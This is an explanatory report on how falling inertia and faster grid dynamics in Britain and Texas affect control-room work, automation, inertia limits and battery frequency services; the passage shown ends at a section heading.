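# Faster grid dynamics, inverter-based resources and the pressure to automate grid control rooms

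## How fast a grid moves and how fast a person can act

An electricity grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so at every moment its power plants have to produce what customers are using plus what the lines lose as heat. A system operator is the body that keeps the grid balanced and secure. Its staff watch the grid from a control room day and night and tell power stations what to produce. For most of the last century those were large coal, gas, nuclear and hydro stations. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries are now replacing many of them. System operators in several countries report that, as a result, conditions on the grid change faster when something breaks and control room staff have more to decide. The usual conclusion is that software must do more of the controlling, some of it without human approval.

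How far that conclusion holds depends on how much time a failure leaves for a person to act and how much time the person needs. Engineers can estimate both, but their estimates for the grid are much better than those for people.

### Frequency, inertia and voltage

Grids carry alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and Australia, and 60 Hz in North America. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the plants supply and rises when they draw less. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) for Great Britain tries to keep it within half a hertz of 50, according to its *Operability Strategy Report* (2026). At 48.8 Hz, relays automatically start cutting customers off, in the first of eight stages that disconnect more demand as the frequency falls further. Bell (2026), a power engineer at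 the University of Strathclyde, describes this scheme in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, which he wrote for Ofgem, the British energy regulator.

Older power stations use synchronous generators, heavy machines that rotate in step with the grid. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, depicts all such machines on a grid as if chains joined them. When one station fails, customers go on using the same power, and the missing part comes from the rotational energy of the remaining machines, which slows them and lowers the frequency.

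The energy in that rotation is the grid's inertia. Engineers measure it in gigavolt-ampere-seconds (GVA·s), and for the calculations below, one GVA·s is the energy of one gigawatt flowing for one second. Denholm and colleagues estimate that a typical 1 GW generator stores about 4 GVA·s, enough to run an average American household for more than a month or to replace the generator's own full output for four seconds. A generator contributes the same inertia at 600 MW as at 1,000 MW, as long as it is spinning in step with the grid, and its staff cannot increase that amount.

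An inverter-based resource feeds the grid through power electronics instead of a directly coupled machine. Solar panels and batteries have no rotating parts, and electronics usually separate a modern wind turbine's rotor from the grid. Cable links that bring in direct current from abroad also connect through electronics. None of these adds inertia automatically, so total inertia falls as they displace synchronous generators. However, their electronics can detect a change of frequency and adjust power many times faster than a steam valve can move. Denholm and colleagues therefore find that these resources reduce the grid's inertia but also reduce how much it needs. Bell takes much the same view of Britain, where NESO already pays batteries to respond quickly to frequency changes. He writes that inertia is very useful, but "any store of energy will do" if it is large enough and can be accessed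 quickly enough.

Control rooms also watch voltage, which differs from place to place, while frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid. Operators raise the local voltage by injecting reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that delivers no net energy, and lower it by absorbing reactive power. Synchronous generators used to do much of both. NESO reports that reactive power now flows from local networks onto the transmission system as solar and wind spread on those networks, and that it pays for extra plants to run, mostly in the South West, to keep voltages in range. A voltage problem can also become a frequency problem, because plants disconnect themselves when the voltage goes too high. Bell asks NESO to look for lessons on this in the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids in April 2025.

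### A 1.8 GW loss, worked by hand

The energy of a spinning machine goes with the square of its speed, so a machine that slows by 1% gives up about 2% of its energy. That is where the 2 comes from in the equation for the rate of change of frequency, or RoCoF, in hertz per second:

RoCoF = lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × stored energy)

The example grid in Denholm and colleagues' guide runs at 60 Hz and has about 115 GVA·s of inertia left after losing 1 GW of generation. Its frequency therefore falls at (1 × 60) / (2 × 115), or 0.26 Hz per second, which matches the guide's figure.

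The British example assumes a loss of 1.8 GW, the largest single unit that the British security standard allows on the transmission system. This is slightly pessimistic for today, because NESO put the largest loss it had to cover at 1.4 GW in March 2026 and expects that to rise to 1.8 GW. An inertia of 300 GVA·s is comfortable, a little above the 276 GVA·s that Bell gives for one recent disturbance. NESO's minimum in March 2026 was 120 GVA·s, and it studied a lower minimum of 102 GVA·s in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025). At 300 GVA·s, the frequency falls at 1.8 × 50 / 600, or 0.15 Hz per second. The table gives the rate for the other inertia levels and shows how long the frequency takes to fall from 50 Hz if nothing responds.

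| Stored energy | RoCoF | Time to 49.5 Hz | Time to 49.2 Hz | Time to 48.8 Hz (customers lose supply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GVA·s | 0.15 Hz/s | 3.3 s | 5.3 s | 8.0 s |
| 120 GVA·s | 0.375 Hz/s | 1.3 s | 2.1 s | 3.2 s |
| 102 GVA·s | 0.44 Hz/s | 1.1 s | 1.8 s | 2.7 s |

A fall of 1.2 Hz takes about 8 seconds on the heavy grid and about 3.2 on the light one. A grid is rarely at exactly 50 Hz when a disturbance begins. NESO assumes a starting frequency of 49.85 Hz in its studies, which cuts the 3.2 seconds to 2.8.

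Treating the fall in frequency as a straight line adds only a small error to this simple sum, because by 48.8 Hz the machines have given up only about 5% of their energy and the rate of fall has hardly changed. Leaving out customers' equipment matters more. Many industrial motors draw less power as the frequency drops, and Denholm and colleagues cite a typical American estimate that a 1% fall in frequency cuts demand by 1% to 2%. On a grid serving 30 GW, a fall to 48.8 Hz would then cut demand by 0.7 to 1.4 GW, a large part of the 1.8 GW lost. Most of that help comes late in the fall, though. In their example, this effect and the inertia of customers' motors together lengthen the time to the first disconnections only from 1.8 seconds to 2.2. They add that the real size of the effect is not well known, and that it should shrink as newer motors with variable-speed drives replace the old ones.

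Real events can also be worse than the equation predicts, because it assumes one loss of fixed size, and a loss can cause others. On 9 August 2019 a short circuit on a single British power line, which cleared quickly, led two large units to disconnect when they should have kept running. Many small generators on local networks then disconnected too, and the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. The event affected over a million customers, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). The problem was the size of the loss, since inertia that afternoon was 210 GVA·s, far above both minimum levels in the table.

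The equation also gives one frequency for the whole grid, but after a disturbance the frequency differs somewhat from place to place. Bell points out that relays in one region may therefore act while identical relays elsewhere do not. NESO's risk studies also use a single-frequency model. Bell accepts this as a first pass provided that NESO chooses cautious values for what the model leaves out, but he wanted more published evidence that it had.

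Halving the lost power slows the fall in frequency as much as doubling the inertia does. An operator worried about a fast fall can therefore pay, hours ahead, for more spinning machines or for the largest plant on the grid to turn down.

### From milliseconds to hours

No grid relies on inertia alone. Layers of control stand behind it, each slower than the one before.

Protection acts fastest. Relays disconnect a faulty line within milliseconds, and on some British routes a scheme called an intertrip disconnects a generator within a fraction of a second when the line carrying its power fails. Next, individual plants respond to the frequency they measure. In a steam or hydro station, the governor does this. The classic governor used a pair of balls hung on a spinning shaft. When the shaft slowed, the balls sank inwards and a lever opened the valve to let in more steam. Electronic sensors now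 do most of the measuring, but the valve still has to move and the steam still has to reach the turbine, which takes seconds. A battery can respond faster because it has no valve to move.

These devices stop the fall in frequency and reverse part of it, but other sources must restore the rest and take over from them before the next failure. In many grids, a central computer arranges this through automatic generation control, which sends selected plants new output levels. Britain relies more on people. NESO explains that its response services start automatically, while reserve, the capacity it holds back for shortfalls, starts only when someone in the control room gives an instruction. Dispatch, which means telling plants and flexible loads how much to produce or consume, then continues from minute to minute.

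| Timescale | What acts | What it does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to a fraction of a second | Protection relays, intertrips | Disconnect a faulty line or a generator | Chooses the settings beforehand |
| Under a second to several seconds | Batteries, governors, automatic voltage regulators | Change power or voltage on their own measurement | Decides beforehand how much to hold ready |
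| Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control, where a grid has it | Brings frequency back to normal | Supervises, and takes over if it fails |
| Minutes | Dispatch of plants and reserve | Replaces the lost power | Issues or oversees the instructions |
| Minutes to half an hour | Operators | Relieve overloaded lines, correct voltages, switch equipment | Decides |
| Hours and longer | Planners | Schedule outages, buy reserve, set limits | Decides, with the help of studies |

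The British security standard, as Bell quotes it, calls the period at the top of this table the "transient" phase. This is typically the first five seconds after a fault, when protection, automatic switching and voltage regulators act. At 120 GVA·s, the unaided fall to 48.8 Hz takes just over three seconds, so it ends within that phase.

### What an operator can do in the time

People still make most of the control decisions in American transmission control rooms, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Department of Energy. The review describes these decisions with a model that Gary Klein first developed from the behaviour of firefighters. An operator notices a cue, such as an alarm or an odd reading, and matches it with remembered events to form an idea of what has happened and what will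 happen next. The operator checks that idea mentally or with a simulation, tries another if it looks wrong, and then acts. Acting often means talking to field crews or another control centre, and the listener repeats the message back before anyone operates a switch.

Control room staff also have to wait for the data that would alert them to a problem. Anderson and colleagues write that a small or mid-sized transmission operator receives thousands of measurements from the field every few seconds. After a 1.8 GW loss on a system with 120 GVA·s of inertia, the frequency could fall below 48.8 Hz before the screens had refreshed more than once or twice.

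Official time limits for operators are measured in minutes. North American rules give operators 15 minutes to return within the limits that guard against cascading failure, and allow them to cut off customers to do it. Operators there must also reassess grid security every 30 minutes. In practice they do so every five, which leaves time to repair the model if a run fails. Bell gives a British example of a line carrying more current than it can bear indefinitely but less than its 20-minute rating. If the operator reduces the flow within 20 minutes, there should be no problem.

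These are all deadlines, not measurements of how long an alert person needs to notice, decide and act, and the true time must often be far shorter. To matter here, though, it would have to be more than a hundred times shorter than the 15 minutes the North American rule allows, because the frequency calculation leaves only 8 seconds on the heavy grid. An operator who did the whole job in 90 seconds, a tenth of the time allowed, would still finish more than a minute after the first customers had lost supply.

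### Too fast for people, or too many for people

Two arguments for automation tend to get mixed up. The first is that some events are over before a person can do anything. The second is that operators have enough time for each decision, but there are too many decisions for the staff on shift. If doubling the number of competent people in the control room would ease the problem, the problem is volume rather than speed.

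In the first seconds after a large loss, the grid moves too fast for people to act. That was as true at 300 GVA·s of inertia as it is at 102, because no operator could catch a falling frequency in 8 seconds. Governors did that job long before there were wind farms. The loss of inertia has therefore taken no work away from operators in those seconds, but it has made some of the old automatic devices too slow and created a need for quicker ones. People contribute earlier, when they have hours to decide how much fast response to buy, how much inertia to keep on the grid and how large a single loss to permit.

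Speed is a bigger problem at the somewhat slower timescales where people act today. NESO describes fleets of batteries and car chargers that switch together, sometimes because a new price period has begun, causing sudden steps in demand. Some of these assets have no limit on how quickly they may change output, and the control room cannot see many of them. Britain had 2.5 GW of flexible demand in 2025, and the government projects 10 to 12 GW by 2030. An operator can prepare for a swing that builds over ten minutes, but automatic response must handle an unannounced step first, and the operator then restores the reserves. Most of NESO's proposals here would change rules and markets rather than automate the operator's work. They include bringing smaller assets into its balancing arrangements, limiting how fast they ramp, and buying more response if needed.

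The argument about volume is newer. NESO reports that network constraints have grown in number and complexity, and that staff have to reconcile data from sources never meant to be used together. They also have to coordinate more often with generators, cable links and network companies, often with less time to do it. NESO expects these pressures to become "increasingly material" from 2027 and warns that they could start to affect the speed and consistency of decisions. These claims come from people who know the work but also have budgets to justify. The warning is also a forecast, and NESO says in the same passage that its teams are managing the growing load successfully. It gives no count of decisions to support the claim. The remedies it lists are better data, computational tools and processes, and closer coordination, all of which leave decisions with the operator.

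Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) write from a similar position in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, as several of them work for the French and Dutch transmission operators. They describe staff swamped by superfluous alarms after equipment upgrades, and more planned outages to coordinate as new wind and solar plants connect. They also expect the system's dynamics to become faster, but in that passage they mean the pace at which market rules, technologies and companies' behaviour change, not how fast grid frequency changes. It is therefore worth checking which kind of change is meant when someone says the grid is speeding up.

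Marot and colleagues also trace how much control-room work has already been automated. Operators once forecast demand, dispatched generation and reconnected every tripped line by hand. Automatic generation control, market software and automatic reclosing now do most of that work. People still do planned switching, study the network for outages, deal with emergencies, and write the logs and reports. Marot and colleagues would automate the logs and reports early, since writing them is tedious and adds nothing to an operator's understanding of the grid. If the problem is the volume of work, this would reduce it without taking any authority from operators.

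### Who has the last word

"Automation" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in who holds authority, and three degrees are enough to sort them.

An advisory tool is software that may calculate, rank and recommend, but nothing happens until a person approves the action or carries it out. Contingency analysis in American control rooms is one example. It simulates the failure of one piece of equipment after another and lists what would overload, and the operator chooses what to do about it.

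The software sends its instructions without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can override it or switch it off. The G-PST Consortium's *Vision for the Control Room of the Future* sketches a similar arrangement, with input from six system operators, including NESO's predecessor and those of Texas, Ireland and Australia. In it, automated control actions go straight to network equipment and market participants, and staff train as supervisors who step in during emergencies or when the automation goes wrong.

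The software acts without a person's approval, and nobody could stop it in time. Protection relays, governors and the relays that disconnect customers at 48.8 Hz have worked this way for decades.

Control is closed-loop when a measurement leads to an action without a person approving each one, so the term covers both software under a human veto and software that acts alone. These differ less in practice than on paper, because a veto works only if someone has time to notice the action, understand it and override it. A supervisor has no time to do this when a battery responds within a second, whatever the procedure says, but a veto can matter a lot for an instruction that takes effect in ten minutes. A high volume of instructions also weakens a veto. An operator who may cancel any of several hundred instructions an hour, but has time to look at only ten, can in practice veto only those ten.

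When software acts without an operator, people control it through its settings, and a wrong setting may go unnoticed until a disturbance. Many small generators in Britain have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes too quickly, which is a sensible precaution if their local network has separated from the main grid. During a national disturbance, however, the same relays can disconnect generators when the grid is already short of power, and the British industry has had to change the settings on tens of thousands of generators. Bell also questions whether the scheme that cuts off customers at 48.8 Hz, as now configured, would still prevent a collapse, because disconnecting a district with a lot of rooftop solar and other local generation also disconnects the power it was producing. He wants checks on the reliability of the control software that generators and batteries run, and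 on how their owners manage updates to it.

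## Great Britain's attempt to run without fossil fuels: inertia limits and measurement

In 2019 National Grid ESO, which ran Britain's transmission system until NESO replaced it in 2024, aimed to be able to run the system on zero-carbon sources alone for short periods by 2025. On some windy days the market now supplies almost nothing but clean power. But the gas power stations left idle also provide inertia and reactive power, so the control room often turns a few of them back on. NESO has to show that it can leave them off, and doing so for one 30-minute period would be enough, according to *Britain's Energy Explained*, its review of 2025.

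### What counts as zero-carbon

NESO tracks progress with a half-hourly indicator, the zero-carbon share of generation on the transmission system, calculated both before and after the control room's actions. Wind, solar, nuclear, hydro, pumped storage and batteries have always counted as zero-carbon. In September 2025, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026), the operator added biomass, to match the government's definition of clean power, and removed combined heat and power (CHP) plants from the calculation. The indicator excludes imports through cable links and generators on local networks, from rooftop solar to small gas engines.

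The change of definition raised the results considerably. In the year to March 2026, the best half-hour reached 97.8% on the new definition and 92.1% on the old one. The old-definition figure was below the 93.5% reached in a half-hour in March 2025. NESO cautions that the later data include adjustments that the earlier data lack. The monthly peak still rose in eight of the twelve months.

NESO announced a record 97.7% zero-carbon generation for the half-hour from 15:30 on 1 April 2025. The market had offered 99.99%, but NESO then added 278.7 MW of gas and raised CHP output from 483 MW to 961 MW to balance supply and demand, manage voltage and increase inertia. Only the gas lowered the score, because the indicator excludes CHP. If the gas was the missing 2.2%, the indicator covered about 12.5 GW of generation, and counting all the CHP as fossil-fuelled would lower the score to about 91%.

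A half-hour on 30 March 2026 scored slightly higher than the record half-hour in April 2025, but NESO did not claim a new record because it had given instructions to CHP plants. NESO still lists April 2025 as a record, although its control room had also intervened then, doubling CHP output.

Britain's zero-carbon record now stands at 98.8%, measured by live metering in the half-hour from 15:30 on 22 April 2026, according to NESO's *Britain's electricity system breaks zero-carbon record*. NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) uses the settlement data behind payments and gives that day's peak as 98.64%, with lower monthly peaks of 94.8% in May and 93.2% in June. NESO's *Britain's Energy Explained* (2026) gives a peak of 95% for September, on a different measure.

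NESO missed its target date for running the grid without fossil fuels, but says it has been able to do so since late 2025 and is waiting for the right conditions. Its studies found that, from October 2025, zero-carbon equipment could keep the system stable within a limited range of demand. For three half-hours in the early morning of 3 February 2026, the market delivered 100% zero-carbon generation and demand was within that range. The control room still turned up gas plants, partly to follow demand and partly to support voltage. NESO does not expect to run a zero-carbon system at night at first, because of stability. Its claim therefore rests on studies that have not yet been tested in operation.

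High scores have become more common. In the year to March 2026, the system spent 54 hours above 95% and about 800 between 90% and 95%. Carbon Brief's *Great Britain has run on 100% clean power for record 87 hours* (2025) uses a looser test, counting the hours in which clean sources produced as much electricity as Britain consumed. Gas plants may still be running in those hours while Britain exports the surplus, so the 87 hours do not show that the system can run without gas plants.

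### The power cut of 9 August 2019

The 2019 power cut changed how Britain sets its inertia limit. The times below come from National Grid ESO's technical report on the power cut, submitted to Ofgem that September.

| Time | What happened | What or who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Lightning strikes a transmission line north of London, and the line clears the fault in under a tenth of a second | Protection relays |
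| Within about a second | About 150 MW of small generators disconnect, the Hornsea offshore wind farm drops 737 MW, and a steam turbine at Little Barford gas station trips with 244 MW | Relays and control systems at the plants |
| The next few seconds | A further 350 MW or so of small generators disconnect | Loss-of-mains relays |
| 16:52:58 | The frequency stops falling at 49.1 Hz | Batteries and other automatic response |
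| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips with 210 MW | Plant protection |
| 16:53:49 | The frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and about 1.1 million customers lose supply | Relays on local networks |
| 16:53:58 | The last gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down with 187 MW | Staff at the power station |
| 16:57 | The frequency is back at 50 Hz | The control room, by instructing more generation |
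| 17:37 | All customers have supply again | Staff at the local network companies |

Every action up to the point when customers lost power was automatic, including the harmful ones. Loss-of-mains relays, which disconnect small generators when their local network separates from the main grid, come in two kinds. Some detect a vector shift, a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave, which a short circuit on a nearby line can also cause. These relays disconnected the first 150 MW of generation. Others measure how fast the frequency is changing, and many of them had a threshold of 0.125 Hz per second.

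The RoCoF equation shows how narrowly that threshold was crossed. Losses in the first second totalled 1,131 MW. With that afternoon's inertia of 210 GVA·s, the frequency would fall at 1.131 × 50 / 420, or 0.135 Hz per second. With 240 GVA·s, the rate would have been 0.118 Hz per second, and the second group of relays might not have tripped. So although the first losses had other causes, the level of inertia helped determine whether another 350 MW of healthy generation disconnected.

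Hornsea, by contrast, disconnected because its voltage control system became unstable when the line fault disturbed the network. Its owner corrected this with a software update. More inertia would not have prevented the disconnection.

The first disconnections came 76 seconds after the lightning strike. An unaided fall in frequency would have taken three to eight seconds, but the automatic response worked, and for half a minute the system seemed to be recovering. That gave operators enough time to notice that something had gone wrong, but not to find several hundred megawatts, instruct the plants and receive the power. The control room restored normal frequency less than five minutes after the strike, and could then let the local network companies reconnect people.

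Cutting off customers also relieved the system less than intended. Ofgem's inquiry, published in January 2020, found that the local companies disconnected about 900 MW of demand, but demand on the transmission system fell by only about 350 MW. Some of the difference was local generation that was disconnected with the customers or tripped for other reasons.

### Setting the minimum

After the power cut, the industry added an annual exercise, the Frequency Risk and Control Report, to the British security standard. In the report, the operator proposes which losses to guard against and how much inertia to keep, and Ofgem approves or rejects the proposal. The minimum inertia depends on the largest loss, the fastest RoCoF that connected equipment will tolerate, and the amount and speed of the available response.

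Rearranging the RoCoF equation gives the inertia needed to stay within a RoCoF limit: lost power × 50 / (2 × the limit). With the old relay threshold of 0.125 Hz per second, a 1 GW loss required 200 GVA·s. The industry has since moved most of those relays to 1 Hz per second, at which even a 1.4 GW loss, the largest that NESO had to cover in March 2026, requires only 35 GVA·s.

Response is therefore the tighter constraint. Present policy requires the frequency to stay at or above 49.2 Hz after the loss of any single unit in NESO's balancing market, together with any small generators that its loss trips through RoCoF relays. The last column of the table shows how long the frequency would take to fall to 49.2 Hz after a 1.4 GW loss if nothing responded, starting from the 49.85 Hz that NESO assumes.

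| Minimum inertia | Where NESO or its predecessor proposed it | Saving that NESO claims | Time to 49.2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA·s | First edition of the report | None (the baseline) | 2.6 s |
| 120 GVA·s | 2023 edition | £258 million so far, compared with staying at 140 | 2.2 s |
| 102 GVA·s, with a stage at 110 | 2025 edition, approved in May 2026 | Up to £96 million a year | 1.9 s |

Lowering the inertia limit from 120 to 102 GVA·s gives automatic response about a third of a second less to work. NESO proposed to compensate by buying another 200 MW of Dynamic Containment, a service in which mostly batteries correct the frequency within about a second. Ofgem accepted that the savings on running machines for inertia far exceed the cost of the extra Dynamic Containment. The savings are based on NESO's own estimates of what it would have spent under the old limit, which nobody can check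 against actual spending.

One respondent to NESO's consultation remarked that the benefit of lowering the limit from 110 to 102 GVA·s looked small. NESO replied that the policy "is not purely cost driven". It said the lower limit would let it operate the system without instructing conventional machines to run for inertia, which would help towards a short zero-carbon period by 2025. In 2022 its predecessor had mentioned a figure as low as 96 GVA·s for that purpose, according to the trade publication Current± in *NESO awards first mid-term stability market contracts*.

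Approval of NESO's proposal to lower the inertia limit from 120 to 102 GVA·s took a year. The panel that looks after the security standard voted for it by four to none in May 2025, with three abstentions. Only about a third of the 15 respondents to Ofgem's consultation supported it, and many disliked the plan to make the whole reduction in five weeks. Ofgem rejected it in December 2025, saying NESO had not shown in numbers why the proposal struck the right balance between cost and risk. Ofgem approved the same limit in May 2026, after NESO had published more evidence and lengthened the trial of lower inertia to at least ten weeks, with criteria to meet before the final step down to 102. According to Ofgem's *SQSS FRCR 2026 Authority Decision* (2026), NESO needs about six months to produce a robust report, so the delay left no time for a 2026 edition.

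Ofgem's published risk figures cannot all be right. In December, Ofgem put the chance of the frequency falling below 49.2 Hz, at 120 GVA·s, at once in 23 years. In May, it put the chance at once in 7.3 years, or once in 23 years with the extra 200 MW of batteries. The same May letter also describes the risk at 102 GVA·s with the extra batteries as equal to the risk at 120 GVA·s without them. The claim that more fast response can offset lower inertia is physically sound and does not depend on these figures, but the two estimates of how often customers should expect a severe frequency drop differ by a factor of about three.

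NESO does not buy additional protection against a network fault that trips a large unit and small generators by vector shift at the same time, or against two units failing together. It calculated that doing so would double its spending on Dynamic Containment and require more of the service than the market could supply. Yet both happened together on 9 August 2019, and protection against a repeat depends on the margin available on the day. That margin has been enough so far. NESO (2026) credits Dynamic Containment with preventing any disruption when three power stations failed simultaneously in 2025, which is encouraging but is only one event.

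### Estimating a quantity that no meter reads

A minimum inertia limit is only useful if the control room knows how close the system is to it, but no instrument directly measures a whole grid's inertia.

The simplest way to estimate the grid's inertia is to add up the energy stored in its synchronous machines. Each machine's stored energy is its rating multiplied by its inertia constant, the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the machine's full output. The control room knows which large units are running and can add them up continuously. It cannot see most of the small generators on local networks or the motors in factories, so it adds an allowance for them, usually in proportion to demand. This allowance is the least reliable part of the estimate, and it matters most when few large machines are running.

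Disturbances provide a check on the inertia estimated from the list of machines. If the system loses 1 GW and the frequency starts to fall at 0.2 Hz per second, the stored energy must have been 1 × 50 / 0.4, or 125 GVA·s. Large losses are too rare for continuous measurement, but power and frequency fluctuate slightly all the time. Sensors on the lines around a region can record the power flowing in or out and the region's frequency, and software then infers the region's inertia from how the two change together. Separating cause from effect is difficult because demand in the region is changing at the same time, and batteries and governors have already begun to respond.

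Engineers can avoid part of that difficulty by making the disturbance themselves, using a device such as a large bank of capacitors to push a known amount of power into the grid and draw it out again in a known pattern. Five megawatts on a system with 150 GVA·s changes the frequency by less than 0.001 Hz per second, which the grid's normal fluctuations hide. The analyst therefore repeats the pattern many times and averages the recordings until the fluctuations cancel out and the response remains. The resulting estimate includes the inertia of motors and small generators as well as power stations. National Grid ESO contracted for two tools, one from GE Digital that uses natural fluctuations and one from Reactive Technologies that injects a signal.

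If the inertia estimate is wrong, so is the estimate of how much time is available to respond. If the control room estimates 102 GVA·s and the true figure is 10% lower, a 1.4 GW loss takes the frequency from 49.85 to 49.2 Hz in 1.7 seconds instead of 1.9. That error might be tolerable alone, but NESO's studies also carry uncertainty about the starting frequency, the size of the loss and how well the response performs.

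NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) compares the measured frequency during a large disturbance on 14 March 2025 with a simulation that used the inertia recorded at the time. The two curves matched closely. This supports the frequency model and the inertia figure together more than it supports either one separately. In the first moments of a fall, only the ratio of lost power to inertia matters, so overestimating both by 10% would leave that part of the curve unchanged. NESO acknowledges that it never knows all the inputs exactly. A consultancy rebuilt the model in other software and obtained the same curves, which shows that the code solves its equations correctly but not that the equations describe the grid.

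NESO uses the same model in the control room. The day before, planners run it on forecast conditions to decide how much response the system will need. On the day, the control room uses it to check whether to add more. Controllers currently instruct only one kind of response this way, a mandatory service from large generators, though NESO is working to extend the process to the battery services. If inertia looks likely to fall below the minimum, the control room pays a synchronous plant to run.

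### The Texan minimum

Texas also has its own grid, and its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes a minimum inertia of 100 GVA·s, which it calls critical inertia. ERCOT explained the reasoning in a 2018 paper, *Inertia: Basic Concepts and Impacts on the ERCOT Grid*. The minimum guards against the loss of 2,750 MW if two nuclear units fail together. Some large customers are paid to let relays disconnect them when the frequency drops to 59.7 Hz. These relays and their switches take up to about half a second to act. Other customers risk being disconnected once the frequency reaches 59.3 Hz.

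With 100 GVA·s of inertia, a 2,750 MW loss makes the frequency fall at 2.75 × 60 / 200 = 0.825 Hz per second, so it takes 0.48 seconds to fall the 0.4 Hz between the two thresholds. With less inertia, other customers could lose supply before those paid to disconnect had finished doing so. The Texas minimum therefore depends on how quickly a particular group of relays reacts, and a faster response would justify a lower minimum. Britain sets a similar minimum for a smaller loss by weighing cost against how often it estimates bad events would occur, which makes its limit easier to adjust but harder for outsiders to verify.

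ERCOT calculates inertia by adding up the inertia of the machines that are running, which it identifies from live status signals sent by generators. It shows controllers the total alongside the critical level, and they can start more synchronous plants if the total gets close to that level.

### Buying stability without buying power

A gas power station that runs only for its inertia also generates electricity that the grid may not need, and the control room then has to turn down a wind farm. Britain has tried to avoid this by buying inertia separately from electricity. A synchronous condenser, or compensator, is a machine that spins in step with the grid without burning fuel. It draws a little power to cover its losses and provides inertia, reactive power and the strong fault current that relays need to recognise a short circuit. Batteries can do something similar with a grid-forming inverter,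 which maintains its own voltage wave. When the grid's frequency falls, its wave lags behind the inverter's, and power flows out of the battery at once, without the battery having to measure the frequency first.

The operator has bought inertia in three rounds, which it called stability pathfinders. Zhou's *GB grid forming deployments experience* lists 12.5 GVA·s in the first round, all from synchronous compensators. It lists 6 GVA·s in the second, for Scotland, from five compensators and five grid-forming batteries. The third round covers England and Wales, with 15 GVA·s from 29 compensators under contracts worth £1.35 billion that end in March 2035. The three rounds total 33.5 GVA·s, a third of the new minimum. Utility Week reported a total of 41 GVA·s, perhaps because it counted the amount contracted rather than the amount requested.

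According to Current±, NESO has since moved to regular markets, with contracts four years ahead for new equipment, one year ahead for existing equipment, and a day-ahead market for the remainder. Availability payments keep the machines available whether or not a controller thinks of them. NESO reports that on 1 April 2025 zero-carbon plant already met most of the 120 GVA·s then required, though the control room still brought on gas.

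### Whose work has grown

Lower inertia requires faster devices and more work from planners and analysts. They now produce a regular risk study, run trials with success criteria, buy stability years ahead and watch for upcoming days when a very high zero-carbon share might be possible.

The evidence suggests that managing inertia adds only a little to the control room's work. When the market leaves inertia below the minimum, someone has to choose a machine and instruct it. NESO reports that such actions came to 22 GWh in March 2026, up from 12 GWh in February. The control room also curtailed 1,473 GWh of wind in March, mostly because lines from Scotland were full. Energy is a rough proxy for work, since one instruction to a gas station can last for hours, but at a ratio of about 1 to 67, curtailment almost certainly takes up more of the shift. Voltage, the other burden that comes with losing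 synchronous plant, is probably larger than inertia, and NESO had to call on more units for it in March than in February.

More wind and solar increases the number of hours in which the market falls short on inertia, while each cut in the minimum reduces that number. NESO says it wants a minimum of 102 GVA·s so that controllers no longer need to start conventional machines for inertia. If the lower limit works as intended, it will mostly eliminate this routine task rather than automate it.

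The work left for staff is harder to count, because it consists of checking on the day that assumptions made in advance still hold. NESO records that in May 2026 the control room delayed a planned network outage because nobody had studied whether a nearby generator would stay stable during a short circuit. The planners had assumed that the generator would trip before its stability became an issue, and the outage waited until someone had verified the tripping times. Outages like this one take place over hours, so the people involved had time to stop.

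## Paying batteries to correct frequency within a second

NESO's plan to run Britain with less inertia depends on another 200 MW of Dynamic Containment. Each battery in the service measures the frequency at its own connection and adjusts its output automatically, so nobody in the control room has to switch it on when a power station fails. People decide the response in advance, through a contract that fixes how much power the battery must give at every frequency. Governors on steam turbines work in much the same way, but they came with the power station. The operator buys fast frequency response as a separate product, from owners who may sell their battery's power to someone else the next day.

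### A curve instead of an instruction

A Dynamic Containment contract sets how much power a battery must supply at each grid frequency. The battery does nothing while the frequency is within 0.015 Hz of 50 Hz, a range called the deadband. As the frequency falls further, output rises gently to 5% of the contracted quantity at 49.8 Hz, then steeply to 100% at 49.5 Hz, and stays there at lower frequencies. A mirror-image service pays batteries to absorb power when the frequency is too high.

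Suppose a battery has a 50 MW contract and the frequency is 49.6 Hz, two-thirds of the way down the steep part of the curve:

Output = 50 × (0.05 + 0.95 × (49.8 − 49.6) / (49.8 − 49.5)) = 34.2 MW

According to NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)*, the battery must start to respond within half a second of a change in frequency and reach full output within one second. It must also be able to hold that output for 15 minutes, which takes 12.5 MWh for a 50 MW contract. Those 15 minutes give the control room time to instruct reserve. On 9 August 2019, the control room took less than five minutes to bring the frequency back to normal.

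The one-second allowance is tight. At 102 GVA·s, a 1.4 GW loss would take the frequency from 49.85 to 49.5 Hz in about a second if nothing responded. A battery that used its whole allowance would still be increasing its output when the frequency reached 49.5 Hz, where the curve requires full power.

A battery providing Dynamic Containment does almost nothing most of the time. Early in the service's life, analysts at Modo Energy estimated in Energy-Storage.news' *What is Dynamic Containment* that it would need more than 5% of the contracted power only 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. Two related services handle smaller deviations, when the frequency is between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz. Dynamic Moderation responds as quickly as Dynamic Containment but acts mostly near the ends of that range, against sudden imbalances. Dynamic Regulation takes up to ten seconds to respond and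 corrects slow drift.

### Three markets, three sets of terms

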